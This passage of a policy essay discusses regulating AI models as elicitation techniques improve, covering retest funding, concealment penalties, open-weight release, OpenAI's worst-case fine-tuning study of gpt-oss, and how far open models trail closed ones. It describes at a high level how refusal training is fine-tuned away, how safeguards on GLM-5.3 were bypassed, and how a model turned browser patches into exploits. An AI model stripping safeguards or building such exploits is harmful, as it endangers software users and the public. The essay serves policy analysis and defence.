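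While models await retesting, the regulator can send the technique to all developers and give them the same deadline to run their own tests. In its framework, Anthropic calls for models of equivalent capability to be held to the same standard. If the regulator restricted only the model that someone happened to test first, attackers could switch to a competitor's model, and companies would learn not to let outsiders test their products.

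An industry body might send such notices faster than a government agency. According to an article in Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The main worry about such bodies is that the industry captures them, and a developer would have an incentive to rank its own models low on the list for retesting.

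### Getting people to report techniques

Developers will often be the first to know about a better technique, because they have the most staff working on their models. They may also want to hide it. Let $L$ be what a company loses by reporting, $F$ the penalty for concealment and $p$ the chance that someone finds out. A company that cares only about money will report if

$$pF > L$$

Suppose that a report would lead to an immediate suspension costing the company $200 million, and that concealment has a 25% chance of being discovered. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $800 million to remove the financial incentive to conceal. If the company could instead keep selling the model while it fixed the problem, at a cost of $10 million, a penalty above $40 million would be enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is too low in either case.

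Regulators should therefore give companies that report promptly a fixed period to fix the problem, unless the danger is immediate. Outside researchers and whistleblowers increase $p$. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research, and ARI would protect employees who disclose violations.

The current proposals don't clearly require developers to report large gains from elicitation. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it limits the term to events such as stolen weights, actual harm or a model deceiving its developer, so a scaffold that works in a test wouldn't qualify. ARI would require confidential filings every quarter and within four business days of a material change, but these concern the automation of AI research. Its blueprint also lets each developer's safety framework set out when the company must notify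 the government, and a regulator could require every framework to include notice of large gains from elicitation.

Reports of new techniques should be confidential at first, since a technique that makes a model better at hacking is useful to hackers. But if only the regulator knows, other developers can't test their own models with the technique. Anthropic suggests a channel for companies to tell the government and each other about attempts to copy their models, and they could use the same channel to share elicitation techniques. The regulator could announce straight away that it had reopened some approvals, and publish the details once developers had fixed the problem. There is little reason to keep a report confidential if it describes a scaffold that is already public.

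### Who pays for retests

If a developer chooses and pays its own tester, the tester has a reason to use a weak scaffold. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts can end up approving systems without real scrutiny, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by the regulator and a levy on the industry, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best.

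A levy on large developers seems the best way to fund retests after a new technique appears. Nobody can predict which company's model will need testing, so a common fund works like insurance, and no company can save money by keeping quiet. Anthropic also supports pooled funding and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random. Its framework would exempt small firms by covering only developers that built models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research and development.

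Restrictions would still place some burden on small firms as customers. A company that has built its product on a restricted model may be unable to replace it quickly, which is another reason to prefer narrow limits on heavy use to a full suspension.

### Lifting restrictions

A regulator should state in any restriction what evidence would end it. In the worked case, the regulator might lift a cap on heavy use if a red team tries for a month and fails to get the public product above 2 hours 35 minutes. It should also lift the cap if the scaffold's gain disappears on new tasks, or if defenders have fixed the kind of flaw the model had learned to exploit.

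The Fable 5 order had no such condition, and when the controls ended, Anthropic still said its models had always been safe, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Other developers therefore learned little about what would satisfy the government next time.

ARI would let federal technical rules be relaxed as safety research advances, but the public would never face "lower safety margins than those set in the previous cycle". This would stop companies from weakening their commitments under competitive pressure. Read literally, though, it would also make regulators keep a wide margin, and so keep restricting models, after the uncertainty that justified it had gone. If better data on how long tasks take people reduced the allowance for error from 2.3 to 1.5, the six-month margin could fall from 5.6 to 3.6 with no increase in risk, but the rule would forbid the change.

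## What can be done about models whose weights are already public?

Filters, usage caps and suspension depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Once people download the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see their requests or switch the model off. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model.

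A published model keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the weights can train it away. According to the think tank CFG, people have already posted thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive this, but Stephen Casper said in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current safeguards fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Some models rarely refuse harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

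Every later improvement in elicitation therefore reaches everyone who has a copy. A regulator can retest a hosted model every few months, but with public weights there is no second decision. The earlier condition for a sound approval becomes

$$m \times A \times G(\infty) \times k \le T$$

where $G(\infty)$, the gain from every technique that people will ever apply to the model, replaces the gain over a fixed approval period. $A$, the gain already available on the day of approval, is also likely to be larger, because holders of the weights can fine-tune them.

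Current rules are poorly suited to models whose weights are already public. The EU code's last resort is recall, which can't reach private copies, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the EU's rules handle such models. The US testing framework reportedly exempts them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous somebody could make the model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They asked whether it would go beyond what people could already get elsewhere, and how much capability stronger elicitation could add.

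They simulated an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The version trained for biology beat o3 by one point on one of four main tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The version trained for hacking improved little and stayed below o3. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

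The biology version was generally the most capable open-weight model, though often by a small amount. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models, so the real difference was probably smaller. Two newer models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had caught up with it in biology by the time OpenAI published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

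The training was expensive, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method rather than repeat the training. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, each of which had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent.

METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders could see that the model mostly scored below o3, but they couldn't tell how close either model was to the "High" threshold. METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

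### How well the test covers later techniques

The study gives good evidence about fine-tuning with 2025 methods, since few attackers could match OpenAI's own training. Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, and none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level exercises. An attacker searching public code offline might manage that many, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

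The evidence about scaffolds is weaker. Wallace and colleagues used simple ones and acknowledged that more elaborate ones might do better. Most of the failures in their hacking tests came from poor general habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. A better scaffold could plausibly fix some of these. The model card describes the hacking scores as likely lower bounds. Rerunning the tests on gpt-oss with 2026 scaffolds would show how much capability the study missed, but nobody seems to have published such a retest.

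Redwood Research doubted that any red team could substitute for the whole machine learning research community, which is roughly who gets the model when a developer publishes its weights. As a consequence, METR noted, OpenAI's scenario did not cover a company that retrained the model extensively for its own purposes and then released the result for others to build on.

Something close to this happened in 2026, although it was the original developer who improved the model. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which used the same base model. The announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain to post-training. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the new version can build complete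 exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 highly.

Anyone who had cleared GLM-5.2 in June would have had to foresee that Z.ai would train it much further and publish the improved weights. Z.ai had more expertise and computing power than most outsiders, and so much extra training probably taught the model new skills as well as drawing out existing ones. But once the improved weights were public, nobody else needed to repeat the work.

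Other developers have since run tests like OpenAI's. Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model Inkling internally, had four outside organisations test it, and ran a worst-case fine-tuning study. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also considers whether a model no more capable than its rivals might still be easier to misuse, for example because it is easier to customise. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

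Governments have also tested models before their weights were released, with less effect on the decision to release them. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary finding that the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had failed to stop it from helping with offensive hacking. According to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (2026), the weights were released anyway.

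### Small steps that add up

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. If attackers can download a similar model today, blocking one more release does little to stop them and deprives everyone else of its benefits. This is a good argument when the models really are interchangeable.

Its weakness is that the baseline moves. Suppose a regulator allows any release that extends the best public cyber time horizon by no more than 20%. Starting from 2 hours, the horizon after $n$ such releases could be

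$$2 \times 1.2^{n} \text{ hours}$$

The eighth release would reach 8.6 hours, above the 8-hour threshold used in earlier examples, although no single release would look important. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Some of their tests had margins of error several points wide, so a small but real step could also go unnoticed. A regulator who uses marginal risk therefore needs a fixed upper limit too.

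New elicitation techniques may improve one model more than another, so two models with equal scores today may not stay equal. Comparisons with closed models are also misleading in that they ignore whether the developer can restrict access later. If a new technique had made o3 dangerous, OpenAI could have restricted it, but it could not do that with gpt-oss, whose weights are public.

### How far open models trail closed ones

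In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat each leading open-weight model on a general index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach Ergo's level, and the US government forced it offline in June. Nobody can do the same to Ergo, because its weights are public, though Ergo may be somewhat weaker than Fable 5 and the index doesn't measure hacking specifically.

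The lag in hacking seems to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026) put it at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They based that estimate on GLM-5.3 in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. UK AISI had earlier found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two models released by June, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones, so public leaderboards may overstate how capable open models are. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated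 them.

The lag is roughly how much warning a regulator gets. If the best closed model gains a dangerous ability today, people may be able to download a model with the same ability in three to seven months.

### The benefits, and the harm so far

Open-weight models let a hospital or a company keep its data on its own computers, adapt the model to its work and pay only for computation. They can also be much cheaper to run. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a model that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves and is small enough to run on a farmer's phone without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models for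 the Māori language.

Many of these users benefit because public weights can't be recalled. A business that runs its own copy of a model can't lose access to it overnight, the way Fable 5's customers did.

People disagree about how much harm a very capable open model would do. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that if Mythos had leaked in April, hacking incidents would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". He noted that little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it". This is some evidence against treating every such release as a catastrophe, but it covers only a few months of hacking, where companies can repair the flaws that attackers use.

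### What a regulator can still do

Before a model's weights are released, a regulator can require a wider safety margin than it would for a hosted model. The margin doesn't have to cover every future improvement in how people use the model, because attackers will usually switch to a stronger open model when one appears. But this holds only if stronger open models keep being released. If regulators stopped those releases, people would keep finding better ways to use the old model, and the margin would have to cover them. I expect wide margins to be most justified in biology, where an attack could do more damage and defences take longer to build.

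Staged release keeps the decision reversible for longer. A developer can first offer the model on its own servers, invite outsiders to look for better elicitation techniques, and publish the weights only when the gains have levelled off. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks was probably too short, since Fasano and colleagues later got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests with simple methods, and several of the revised capability estimates from earlier years took months to appear. However, a longer delay would make legitimate users wait, and a national regulator can impose it only on developers under its jurisdiction, while the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

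Testing a model after its release can still warn defenders. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its weights came out, too late to affect the release but early enough to tell defenders what to expect. More specific tests are more useful. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks exploited the delay between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it, so Mozilla could reduce the danger by shortening that delay.

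When a broadly useful elicitation technique appears, testers should also retest older public models with it. These tests need strong scaffolds and large budgets, because weaker tests would detect dangerous capabilities late.

The remaining option is to protect likely targets. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. Preparation can achieve a lot in a few months. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open-weight model existed. A regulator could start such work as soon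 as a closed model crosses a threshold, before an open one catches up.

Three to seven months is much less useful against biological threats, because nobody can deploy a vaccine or a new laboratory control as quickly as a software update. Wallace and colleagues call for broader investment in society's resilience to such threats, and that work would have to begin well before any test shows a public model is dangerous.
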